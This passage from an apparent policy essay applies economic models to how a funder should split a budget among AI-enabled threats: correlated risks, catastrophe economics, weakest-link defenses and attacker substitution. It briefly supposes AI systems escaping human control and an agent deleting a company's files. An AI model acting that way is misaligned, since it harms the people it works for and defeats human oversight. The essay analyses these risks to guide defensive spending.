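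The model also requires fewer guesses, because four loadings determine the correlations for all six pairs of the four threats. Suppose cyberattacks have a loading of 0.8, biological attacks 0.6 and manipulation 0.3, and each has a 10 percent chance of occurring. Cyber and biological attacks then coincide 3.1 percent of the time, while biological attacks and manipulation coincide 1.6 percent of the time. The low loading for manipulation reflects the persuasion experiments, but all three loadings are illustrative, and a funder would have to get real ones from experts.

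A benchmark correlation needs adjusting before it goes into the table, because ability is only part of what drives each threat. Suppose hacking and biology abilities have a correlation of 0.7, close to Epoch AI's figure for benchmarks in different categories, and each ability accounts for half of the variance in the pressure behind its threat. If intent, materials and the other influences are independent, the correlation between the two pressures is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The threats then coincide 2.4 percent of the time, whereas using 0.7 directly would give 4.7 percent. If the other influences are linked too, for example because one open-weight release gives several kinds of attackers access to the same model, the figure would be higher than 2.4 percent.

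Another reason for caution is that part of the correlation in the benchmark data comes from the steady improvement of models over time, which forecasters can already build into each threat's probability. C stands only for the part of AI progress that a funder cannot foresee. If everyone knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2028, both threats might be more likely than they are now, but capability would no longer make them correlated, because no surprise in capability could affect both at once.

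The surprises can still be large. The length of hacking task that a model can complete would grow 8-fold in two years if it doubled every 8 months, and about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI replaced the first estimate with the second within three months, and new models soon improved faster than the second estimate predicted.

### Acting on the driver

If several threats share a driver, anything that slows that driver reduces all of them. For the two threats with loadings of 0.71, an international agreement that lowered general capability by half a standard deviation over the budget period would cut the chance of each threat from 10 to 5.1 percent and the chance of both from 3.2 to 1.3 percent. The expected loss would fall from 20 to 10.2. A cyber defense that cut the cyber threat alone by the same amount would reduce the expected loss only to 15.1.

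This matters even to a funder who minimizes expected loss, because an action that lowers several probabilities at once is worth the sum of its effects. Correlation by itself still makes no difference to that funder. The benefit is greatest for threats with high loadings. If manipulation has a 10 percent chance and a loading of 0.3, the same agreement would reduce that chance only to 7.6 percent.

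But one funder has little influence over the pace of AI. Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and The Straits Times lists human control and independent verification among the principles Burnham has set out. Suppose £10 million spent on verification methods raised the chance of an agreement like the one above by one percentage point. That would reduce the expected loss by about 0.1, the same as cutting a single threat from 10 to 9.9 percent. The large effect of an agreement therefore isn't enough to justify the spending, though it could still be worthwhile if direct defenses were expensive.

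Slowing AI also has drawbacks that the model doesn't include. Defenders use the same capabilities as attackers, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent AI models. A general slowdown would delay those advances as well as the attacks, and it would also delay AI's benefits in medicine and other fields.

A funder may achieve more by weakening the connection between capability and harm. Safeguards can help do this, but they don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Safeguard strength seemed to depend mostly on developers' effort. Safeguards do little once a model's weights are public, but removing hazardous material from the training data might still help, because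 users cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired. AISI describes the evidence as early and says it is unclear how well the technique works in practice. If it works for biology, it would lower the biological threat's loading on general capability without slowing progress elsewhere.

Defenders can also use the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. That is long enough to find and fix many software flaws, but not to build a biosecurity laboratory and hire its staff. Work on defenses that take years to build has to start before any model has the capability.

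Measuring general AI progress is valuable too. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, nearly nine-tenths of double disasters occur in the one-sixth of futures where capability is more than one standard deviation above expectations. Regular tests could show that the world was heading for one of those futures before the harm arrived, which is a reason to fund a testing body such as AISI. A funder could also hold back part of the budget and, if test results ran well ahead of forecasts, spend it on defenses that work quickly, such as finding and fixing software flaws.

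## How averting one catastrophe changes the value of averting the others

The threats that remain affect how much a funder gains by removing one. They reduce the gain if the world could not recover from a catastrophe, but may increase it if recovery is possible.

### When no recovery is possible

If the two earlier threats, each with a 10 percent chance, are both terminal and independent, the chance of disaster is 19 percent. Removing one threat lowers it by 9 percentage points, to 10 percent, and removing the other eliminates the remaining 10. The first removal lowers the risk by less because both catastrophes would have struck in 1 percent of futures, where averting only one saves nobody.

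If the two always coincide, removing one threat gains nothing, and removing both gains 10 points.

In general, removing a threat changes the outcome only in futures where that threat would have struck and no other would. The gain is therefore

(chance that the threat strikes) × (chance that no other strikes, given that this one does)

Removing a threat lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by the chance that the threat strikes alone. This equals the chance that at least one threat strikes minus the chance that at least one of the others does. For the two independent threats, each with a 10% chance of striking, the reduction is 10% × 90% = 9 percentage points. In the one-factor model with a correlation of 0.5, both threats strike 3.2% of the time, so each strikes alone 6.8% of the time, and removing one lowers that chance by 6.8 points. The rule assumes that removing a threat leaves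 the others unchanged. If would-be bioterrorists turned to hacking instead, the gain would be smaller.

If four independent threats each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, removing them one after another raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10 percentage points. Economists call such purchases complements because each one raises the value of the next.

When defenses are complements, the funder has a reason to spread its money. The reason is weak for two independent threats that each have a 10 percent chance of causing disaster. Eliminating one leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster, while halving the chance of each leaves 9.75 percent. The reason is much stronger for threats that always coincide. Suppose the same money buys either a perfect defense against one threat or a defense against each that works half the time, independently of the other. The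 perfect defense leaves the chance of disaster at 10 percent, because the other threat still causes it. The two weaker defenses cut it to 7.5 percent, because both work a quarter of the time.

A funder that can afford very little may do better to ignore threats that coincide. Suppose threats A and B always occur together, with a 10 percent chance, and threat C is independent of them, with a 6 percent chance. If the funder can afford to remove only one threat, it should choose C, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Removing only A or only B gains nothing, because the other would still occur. If the funder can afford to remove two, it should choose A and B, which cuts the chance by 9.4 points. A funder that chose the best purchase one at a time would buy C first and then find that neither A nor B alone added anything.

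### What society would pay to avert a catastrophe it can survive

Most AI-enabled attacks would make society poorer without destroying it. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models such disasters as cuts in consumption. It measures the benefit of averting one by society's willingness to pay, the largest fraction of its present and future consumption that it would give up to avert the disaster. The cost is the fraction it would actually have to give up.

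Willingness to pay depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. When consumption halves, the value of an extra pound stays the same if relative risk aversion is 0, doubles if it is 1, and quadruples if it is 2. Martin and Pindyck note that economists usually put it between 2 and 5, or even higher.

Their simplest example has two dates and a risk aversion of 2. Consumption today is 1. Two catastrophes are certain to strike at the later date unless society averts them, and each halves consumption at that date. Welfare is

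−(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later)

so a number closer to zero is better.

| | Consumption later | Welfare before costs | Welfare if each costs 35% to avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1/4 | −5 | −5 |
| Avert one | 1/2 | −3 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 1 | −2 | −4.73 |

Giving up a fraction w of consumption at both dates divides welfare by 1 − w. Society would pay up to 40 percent of consumption to avert one of the two catastrophes, because paying that much lowers welfare from −3 to −3/0.6 = −5, the same as doing nothing. By the same calculation, it would pay up to 60 percent to avert both. If only one catastrophe existed, averting it would raise welfare from −3 to −2, and society would pay up to 33 percent.

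The other catastrophe raises the willingness to pay from 33 to 40 percent because it would leave people poor at the later date, making each remaining pound matter more to them.

Now suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since it is worth 40 percent. But the last column of the table shows that society does best by averting exactly one. Averting the remaining catastrophe is then worth only 33 percent, which is less than it costs. The projects are substitutes, because buying one makes the other less valuable.

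### Choosing a set of catastrophes to avert

Martin and Pindyck's full model has many kinds of catastrophe. They strike at random, independently of each other and possibly more than once, and each strike permanently cuts consumption. To compare sets of projects, Martin and Pindyck convert each willingness to pay w and each cost τ into utility terms, with η for relative risk aversion:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

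The best set is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the B's) / (the product of the (1 + K)'s)

They summarize this as "benefits add, costs multiply." Doing nothing has a value of 1. With a risk aversion of 2, a value of 1.2 is as good for society as a permanent 20 percent rise in consumption.

In one of their examples, also with a risk aversion of 2, averting catastrophe A is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either B or C is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth. In utility terms, averting A has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting B or C has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25 each.

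| Catastrophes averted | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 1.33 |
| B | 1.28 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose A. But the best choice is to avert B and C and accept the risk of A. Adding A to that pair would lower the ratio, because it would multiply the numerator by 3.2/2.2, or about 1.45, and the denominator by 1.5. A government that chose one project at a time would start with A, add B and then stop at a ratio of 1.39, because adding C would lower it.

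When society is already averting one catastrophe, averting another is worthwhile only if its B/K is greater than 1 plus the first one's B. Suppose risk aversion is 3, and averting the first catastrophe is worth 60 percent of consumption and is cheap enough that society will certainly do it. Averting the second is worth 20 percent by itself and costs 10 percent. Its B/K is 2.4, which is below the required 6.25, so society should not avert it. Society would pay at most 61.7 percent of consumption to avert both, compared with 60 percent for the first alone.

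Martin and Pindyck also apply the model to seven real threats, with numbers they call rough and largely illustrative. For bioterrorism, they assume about a 4 percent chance each year, an average loss of about 3 percent of consumption and a prevention cost of 3 percent. Eliminating it is worth 4.7 percent of consumption at a risk aversion of 2 and 7.9 percent at 4. Yet the best set of threats to avert includes bioterrorism at 2 but not at 4. Higher risk aversion adds even more to the value of averting the largest disasters, such as a "mega-virus," and averting those raises the benefit needed to justify averting any other threat.

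The model assumes that catastrophes are independent, but it can handle a policy that averts several at once. Safeguards that stopped an AI model from helping with pathogens or hacking would count as a single project, with both benefits and one cost.

### When separate cost-benefit tests work

If relative risk aversion is exactly 1 (logarithmic utility), society should avert each catastrophe for which the benefit of averting it exceeds the cost, whatever it does about the others. This is because halving consumption then reduces welfare by the same amount whether people start rich or poor. In the example with two dates, averting one catastrophe would be worth 29 percent of consumption whether or not society also averted the other.

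Few real programs eliminate a threat, so Martin and Pindyck also consider partial reductions. In their model, making a catastrophe 30 percent less frequent brings 30 percent of the utility benefit of eliminating it. Measured in consumption, however, the first part of the reduction is worth the most. With a risk aversion of 2, if eliminating a catastrophe is worth 40 percent of consumption, halving its frequency is worth 25 percent.

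Costs determine whether this favors spreading the budget or concentrating it. If two partial reductions together cost the same as a single larger one, society should generally avert each catastrophe completely or not at all, with at most one exception. If the first reductions are cheap and the last ones prohibitively expensive, it should reduce every catastrophe to some extent, though by less than evaluating each one separately would suggest. This second cost pattern resembles the diminishing returns of most defenses.

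Allowing partial reductions can even change which catastrophe a society should avert fully. In another of their examples, a society that must avert each of two catastrophes fully or not at all should avert only the more expensive one. If it can make partial reductions, it should fully avert the cheaper one and reduce the frequency of the more expensive one by 37 percent.

### Thorstad's argument about background risk

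A society that survives this century's threats still has to survive those of the next. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that this greatly reduces the value of preventing any one kind of extinction.

Suppose the total risk of extinction is r in every century, and b of it comes from biology. A program cuts this century's biological risk by 1 percent of its current level and has no effect on later centuries. The chance that the program saves humanity is 0.01b. If it does, humanity lasts another 1/r centuries on average, counting this one, so the expected gain is 0.01b/r centuries. That average is 100 centuries if r is 1 percent, but only 5 if r is 20 percent.

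Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion biosecurity program that Millett and Snyder-Beattie proposed as an example in 2017. With ten billion people alive and a biological risk of 0.5 percent per century, the program would cost $50 per year of life saved if the total risk is 1 percent, and $1,000 if it is 20 percent. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so on these figures a high total risk is a reason to give to the charities instead.

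Lasting reductions in risk are complements in this model. Suppose each century has a 10 percent risk of extinction from biology, 10 percent from AI and 1 percent from everything else, and no two kinds occur in the same century. Humanity can expect to survive 3.8 more centuries. Permanently removing the biological risk raises that to 8.1, and removing the AI risk as well raises it to 99. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) similarly says that reducing one particular risk doesn't solve the problem, because we would have to reduce all of them.

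Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) considers reducing the total risk rather than one part of it. It finds that halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. A higher risk puts more lives at stake now, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel out.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, economic growth or settling other planets will end the danger soon, but leaves aside the argument that AI itself might end it.

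### Replies to Thorstad

In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall objects to treating every risk as one that recurs each century. Some dangers, such as asteroids, do recur, but the arrival of AI far more capable than people may be a danger humanity passes through only once. If so, extending today's high risk into every later century exaggerates future risk. Rendall guesses there is a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

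Even a small chance of a safe future greatly raises the average time humanity would last. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent per century forever and a 10 percent chance that it drops to 0.1 percent per century after this one. If humanity survives this century, it would then last 5 centuries on average in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The average over both cases is 104.5 centuries, about 21 times the average under Thorstad's constant 20 percent risk.

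The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity survives long enough to reach it. Preventing an extinction is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if survival were guaranteed. That is still a huge amount for someone who thinks the future could hold an enormous number of people.

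I find the replies convincing on the mathematics, because using one average level of risk hides the safe futures that contain most of the expected centuries. But if a funder accepts them, the case for prevention rests on a guess about whether the world will ever become safe, which no data can yet settle.

This dispute matters more for deciding how large the budget should be than for dividing it among terminal threats. If a defense reduces risk only in this century, the future it protects is equally long whether the threat is a pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system. The factor 1/r therefore multiplies the value of both defenses and doesn't change their ranking. It does affect the choice between preventing extinction and preventing lesser harms.

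### Why the two arguments point in opposite directions

Martin and Pindyck conclude that other threats usually make averting a given catastrophe more valuable, while Thorstad concludes that they make it less valuable. Repeating the two-date example at different levels of risk aversion shows why they disagree.

| Relative risk aversion | Worth of averting one catastrophe if it is the only one | Worth if the other will also strike |
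|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% of consumption | 17% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |

One catastrophe changes the value of averting another in two ways. It leaves less for the other to destroy, since losing half of a half is a smaller loss than losing half of the whole. It also makes people poorer, so each pound they lose hurts more. The first effect is stronger when risk aversion is below 1, and the second when it is above 1. At exactly 1 they cancel out, so separate cost-benefit tests work.

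Extinction is the extreme case of the first effect, because it leaves nothing for a later catastrophe to destroy and nobody to feel the loss. Thorstad also adds up the value of future centuries without giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Martin and Pindyck's model can't represent extinction when risk aversion is above 1, because welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so society would give up almost everything to avoid any chance of extinction.

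How averting one catastrophe changes the value of averting another depends on whether anything would remain after the first and, if so, how much more a further loss would hurt. Most cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns would leave a society that could recover, so Martin and Pindyck's reasoning fits them better. The rule for terminal catastrophes fits loss of control or an engineered pandemic only in their most extreme forms. Rendall points out that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

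A terminal threat reduces the value of preventing a recoverable one, but usually not by much. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity won't survive to see a cyberattack, and the two dangers are independent, preventing the attack is worth 10 percent less.

### When the budget is too small for this to matter

The difficulties that Martin and Pindyck describe arise when projects take or save a large part of a society's consumption. In an earlier version of the paper, Martin and Pindyck (2014) note that society should avert A, B and C in the three-catastrophe example if all the costs and benefits are small enough, and halving them is sufficient.

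The six British security lines total £479 million, less than 0.02 percent of an economy that produces about £3 trillion a year. Costs of that size barely change how much an extra pound matters. But the benefits could still be large, and they raise the hurdle for other projects. With a risk aversion of 2, programs whose combined benefit is worth 1 percent of consumption (about £30 billion a year for Britain) raise the hurdle from 1 to about 1.01. With a risk aversion of 4, it rises to about 1.03. If the combined benefit is below 1 percent of consumption, a funder can safely ignore the effect, because the errors in its estimates of costs and benefits will be far larger.

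A cheap program could exceed that level only if it were extraordinarily effective. On Martin and Pindyck's rough figures, eliminating the risk of a mega-virus is worth 16 percent of consumption and would raise the hurdle to 1.19, but a laboratory that made a mega-virus 1 percent less likely would raise it only to 1.002. Many small projects can also add up. If risk aversion is 2 and each project is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should stop after 17, having given up more than a fifth of its consumption. Among AI policies, a long international slowdown of AI progress might cost enough for the effect to matter.

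When the budget is fixed, whatever its size, this effect barely changes how the money should be divided. All sets of projects that use up the budget cost about the same, so the best set in Martin and Pindyck's full model is the one with the largest total utility benefit. The level of other risks changes all those benefits in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which total is largest. Martin and Pindyck's warning is therefore mainly about how much to spend overall.

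When catastrophes are terminal, even a funder with a small budget has to take the other threats into account. Suppose a funder can buy only a 1 percent chance of stopping each of two 10 percent threats. If the threats are independent, the two defenses together reduce the chance of disaster by 0.18 percentage points. If the threats always coincide and the defenses work independently, both defenses must work to avert disaster, so they reduce its chance by only 0.001 points. Making the circumstances that produce both threats 1 percent less likely would reduce the chance of disaster by 0.1 points. A small funder facing terminal threats that nearly always coincide should therefore look first for a way to act on their shared cause.

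## How efforts combine into protection

Most defenses against AI threats depend on the work of many organizations. Companies that make DNA to order check what customers are buying, hospitals install software updates, and AI developers test their own models. The effect of a grant to one of them depends on how its work combines with everyone else's.

Economists had usually assumed that such efforts simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities, in which only the smallest effort counts or only the largest. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n organizations and X is the protection they all share, the rules are:

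- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three ways efforts combine. If a wall's strength depends on the total work of its builders, their efforts follow the summation rule. If the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, the wall is a weakest-link defense. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the walls are a best-shot defense.

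### Dividing a fixed sum among three sites

Suppose a planner has £12 million for three sites, and a unit of protection costs £1 million at site A, £2 million at B and £3 million at C.

Under the weakest-link rule, raising one site above the lowest adds no protection, so the planner should bring all sites to the same level. One unit at every site costs £6 million, so the budget buys two units everywhere, and the most expensive site gets half the money. Under summation, the planner should spend the whole budget at A, where protection is cheapest. Under the best-shot rule, money spent anywhere except the best-protected site is wasted, so the planner should again spend everything at A.

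| Rule | Best spending on A, B and C | Protection | Protection from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | £2m, £4m, £6m | 2 | 1.3 |
| Summation | £12m, 0, 0 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Best shot | £12m, 0, 0 | 12 | 4 |

Summation and best shot give the same answer here only because each site's cost per unit of protection stays constant. Suppose instead that the sites are identical and each one's protection is the square root of its spending in millions. An even split then gives each site 2 units, for a total of 6, while putting everything into one site gives it about 3.5. The even split is now better under summation, but concentrating the money is still better under best shot.

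Sites also rarely start from nothing. Suppose three sites already have 1, 3 and 6 units, and each further unit costs £1 million at any site. With a weakest-link defense, a planner with £4 million should spend £3 million on the lowest site and £1 million on the middle one, bringing both to 4. With a best-shot defense, the planner should spend all £4 million on the strongest site.

### How other contributors react

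A funder is rarely the only one spending on a defense, and the others may change what they spend in response to the funder's spending. In Varian's model, each participant weighs its own benefit from a working system against its own costs. Under summation or best shot, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because the others gain nothing by exceeding it.

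Suppose two companies share a system. Company A would spend £5 million protecting it if no one else did, and company B would spend £2 million. Under summation, A spends £5 million and B spends nothing. If a funder then pays for £1 million of work at B, A cuts its spending to £4 million and the total stays at £5 million. The grant would have to exceed £5 million to add any protection.

Under the weakest-link rule, both companies spend £2 million, assuming each trusts the other to do so. If the funder pays for another £1 million of work at B, on condition that B keeps up its own spending, A has a reason to raise its spending to £3 million, so the £1 million grant adds £2 million of work in total.

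Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who contributed in turn. As the theory predicts, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. A grant is therefore least likely to displace other people's spending on a weakest-link defense. But private spending falls furthest short of what society needs under the other two rules, so a funder that can afford a large grant may still do more good there.

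Varian finds that when participants' costs differ, adding participants makes a summation system more reliable, because someone is likely to have low costs, and a weakest-link system less reliable, because someone is likely to have high costs. A government can require every participant to meet a legal standard of care, which Varian shows can bring a weakest-link system to the best level of effort, but a foundation has to rely on grants and persuasion.

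### Which rule fits which AI defense

Screening DNA orders is close to a weakest-link defense. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may try to order its genetic material, and a supplier can refuse if the sequence matches a known hazard. Suppose nine of ten suppliers stop 95 percent of dangerous orders and the tenth doesn't screen. An attacker who knows which supplier doesn't screen can always get the order filled. Improving the other nine to 99 percent makes no difference to this attacker, while bringing the tenth up to 95 percent cuts the chance that a single order succeeds to 5 percent.

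The weakest-link rule is less strict when an attacker doesn't know which suppliers screen poorly. One order to a supplier chosen at random succeeds 14.5 percent of the time, which depends on the average quality of screening, as under summation. An attacker who orders from three different suppliers succeeds 40 percent of the time. Screening therefore becomes more of a weakest-link defense as attackers get better at searching, unless suppliers warn each other about the orders they refuse.

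Vaccine development is mostly a best-shot problem. A country facing an outbreak needs one vaccine that works, and a second, slightly worse one adds little. This favors backing the strongest team, although not knowing which candidate will succeed is a reason to back several.

Public media literacy fits summation better than the other rules. Each person who learns to check where a recording came from reduces the number of people who are easily fooled, even if their neighbors learn nothing. Money should go first to the groups that are cheapest to reach and teach, then to others as returns fall. Within a company, though, one employee who believes a faked call from the chief executive may cause a large loss, so training against such fraud has to reach everyone who can make a payment.

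Safety practice across AI developers is the hardest to classify. If one system that escapes human control could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety is determined by the weakest link, which is the least careful developer among those whose models are capable enough to be dangerous. The number of developers with such models can grow quickly, since the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking.

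The weakest-link rule fits the extreme case, but it is a poor guide to preventing everyday failures. Most failures of AI systems would be much smaller. An agent that deletes a company's files harms that company, and the damage from many such failures adds up. To reduce this damage, a funder could do the most good at the developer with the most users, even if that developer is already fairly careful. Safety research follows a best-shot rule, because once one laboratory publishes a technique that works, every developer can use it.

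It is also hard to act on, because the least careful developer may refuse both money and advice. If that happens, more grants to careful developers do little against the extreme case, and defenses that work no matter whose system fails, such as Britain's new unit for detecting uncontrolled agents, become more valuable.

### Several rules within one threat

Software patching follows a different rule at each stage. Writing the patch is a best-shot effort, because one good fix serves everyone who uses the software. Installing it within a network is closer to a weakest-link effort. If a hospital updates 990 of its 1,000 computers, an attacker can still enter through the other ten, though barriers inside the network may limit the damage. Across the country, the benefits add up, since each hospital that secures its network protects its own patients.

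Different parts of a biosecurity budget also follow different rules. Screening needs money wherever it is weakest, vaccine development needs a few strong teams, and each vaccinated person adds to the total protection. A funder that applied one rule to the whole budget would either spread its vaccine development money too thinly or give all its screening money to the best supplier.

The stages also affect each other. An attack has to get past screening before a vaccine is needed, so a gap in screening makes the vaccine more valuable. If a foreign supplier refuses to screen and the funder can't influence it, a determined attacker will get the material anyway. The money that would have gone to better screening at home would then do more good if spent on vaccine development.

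### Attackers who choose

Defenses that share no wall or network can still have a weakest link if an attacker can choose which target to strike. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) studies how a defender should divide a budget among several sites when the attacker chooses where to strike. In the baseline case, spending on one site does not affect the security of the others.

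A site's attractiveness is the value of a successful attack to the attacker multiplied by the attack's chance of success. The attacker chooses the most attractive site, so the defender should spend on that one first. Once it is only as attractive as the next site, the defender should spend on both so that their attractiveness falls together, then include a third, and so on until the money runs out.

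Suppose an attacker could use AI for a cyberattack (attractiveness 100), a biological attack (60) or a manipulation campaign (30). For simplicity, suppose each £1 million spent defending against one of these lowers its attractiveness by 10.

| Budget | Spending on cyber, biological, manipulation | Attractiveness left |
|---|---|---|
| £4m | £4m, 0, 0 | 60, 60, 30 |
| £6m | £5m, £1m, 0 | 50, 50, 30 |
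| £10m | £7m, £3m, 0 | 30, 30, 30 |
| £13m | £8m, £4m, £1m | 20, 20, 20 |

Spending the whole £6 million on cyber defense would lower the attractiveness of a cyberattack to 40, but the attacker would switch to a biological attack, which has an attractiveness of 60. The last £2 million would therefore add no protection. Defense against manipulation gets no money until the budget passes £10 million, because no attacker would choose manipulation below that level.

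Unlike simple weakest-link spending, this approach equalizes the attacker's prospects across targets rather than the amount of protection, so an unattractive target can safely stay undefended. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion and criticizes a US formula that guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of federal terrorism preparedness grants. Protecting places that terrorists are unlikely to attack wastes money and can push attacks toward more damaging targets.

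In Bier's model, attackers and defenders can value targets differently, and the defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. As a result, a target can be too secure. Suppose the defender would lose 10 from a successful cyberattack and 100 from a successful biological attack, and a biological attack succeeds 20 percent of the time. The attacker may value a successful cyberattack half as much as a successful biological attack, equally, or twice as much, and the defender considers these three possibilities equally likely.

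If cyberattacks succeed 50 percent of the time, all three kinds of attacker choose them, and the expected loss is 5. If better defenses cut the success rate to 15 percent, only the attacker who values cyberattacks most still chooses them. The other two switch to biological attacks, and the expected loss rises to 13.8. The defender would have done better to keep cyber defense as it was, or to improve biological defense first.

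Uncertainty about the attacker is also a reason for the defender to hedge. Bier notes that nobody would spend an entire security budget on smallpox, because attackers may be unable to get the virus or unwilling to start an epidemic that could reach their own communities. Bier also finds that a defender usually gains by making its defenses public, since only visible defenses steer attackers elsewhere.

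Hardening sites one at a time works poorly when many targets are equally valuable. If a gang can choose among thousands of hospitals, securing fifty of them mostly changes which hospital it attacks. A patch that reaches every hospital works better, and so does anything that makes attacks less profitable, such as backups that let a hospital restore its records without paying a ransom.

Separate departments make the problem worse if each cares only about its own threat, because each then has a reason to push attackers toward the others. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) describes countries that overspend as each tries to deflect the same terrorists to the others. Free riding leads to too little spending and deflection can lead to too much, so a single funder that compares all the threats can improve on both.

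### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Airports in the United States began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before that, terrorists and other hijackers had seized more than 16 planes per quarter worldwide. An early analysis of hijackings alone found an immediate and lasting drop of almost 11 per quarter.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at other kinds of attack. They examined six policies using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their main tool, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each kind from recent numbers of every kind, so it can detect one kind rising as another falls. They combined it with intervention analysis, which estimates how much each number shifted when a policy began.

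Sandler reports that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell by 14 per quarter, but hostage-takings that didn't involve planes rose by almost 12 and assassinations rose by 7. Threats also fell, but the extra hostage-takings and assassinations outnumbered the hijackings prevented. When the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on diplomatic targets fell from about eight to just over three per quarter, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the compounds increased.

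The attacks that replaced hijackings could also be worse. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Hijackers also found ways around the detectors. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, as some attackers carried plastic guns or bottles of liquid they said was flammable.

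CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarizes a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley of five studies of airport security. Across the studies, tighter security reduced hijackings by about 6 per period and increased other attacks by about 7. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This supports the original finding, but four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not independent tests. Comparing attacks before and after a policy also can't fully separate its effect from the effects of other changes at the time.

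### What a narrow defense is worth

Suppose a defense prevents N attacks that would each have caused a loss of L. For each attack it prevents, attackers carry out s replacements, each causing a loss of M. The net benefit is

N × (L − sM)

A defense that prevents ten attacks, each of which would do £1 million of damage, saves £10 million if none of the attackers switch to other attacks. If half switch to something equally harmful, it saves £5 million. If half switch to something twice as harmful, it saves nothing. The estimates for metal detectors put the number of new attacks at 19 for every 14 hijackings prevented. If we leave aside the fall in threats, the detectors reduced total harm only if the average new attack did less than 74 percent as much damage as a hijacking.

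Substitution matters even to a funder that minimizes expected loss, because it means that spending against one threat changes the others. Budget models often leave this out. Akbari and MacKenzie multiply each hazard's probability by a factor between 0 and 1 for every project, so no project in their model can make another hazard more likely, even though their list of hazards includes cyberattacks and bombings. In an earlier working paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell makes the same criticism of the US Department of Homeland Security, arguing that its method doesn't treat terrorists as fully strategic and can seriously misallocate money.

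How readily attackers would switch between AI threats is much less clear. Hijackings and kidnappings are close substitutes because both can bring ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity. A ransomware gang wants money, so if hospitals become too hard to attack, it will probably move to schools rather than to pathogens. A state or extremist group that wants to disrupt an election might move more easily between hacking and manipulation. A funder should therefore expect more switching within a threat than between threats, and be most suspicious of defenses that protect only one kind of target or one AI model.

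Broad defenses avoid the problem. Sandler recommends reducing terrorists' resources, which should reduce all kinds of attack together. Powell considers intelligence and border security, which can protect every site at once. Against AI threats, police work against criminal groups and safeguards that block help with both hacking and pathogens would have the same advantage. However, one flaw in a shared safeguard could expose several targets at once. Direct action against attackers can also provoke retaliation. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that terrorist attacks on US and British interests rose sharply for three months after the United States bombed Libya in 1986.

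More defense spending does not always discourage an attacker who stays with the same target. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, show that an attacker may respond to a stronger defense by reducing effort, because success is less likely, or by increasing it to compensate. In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, the side with the lower cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain wins. AI can change the result by making attacks cheaper.

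### Accidents and loss of control

Floods and accidental laboratory leaks happen without an attacker choosing the weakest target. Protecting one town from flooding doesn't usually shift the flood to another, and preventing a leak at one laboratory doesn't make a leak elsewhere more likely. For these threats, a funder can go back to comparing marginal returns, without trying to make targets equally attractive.

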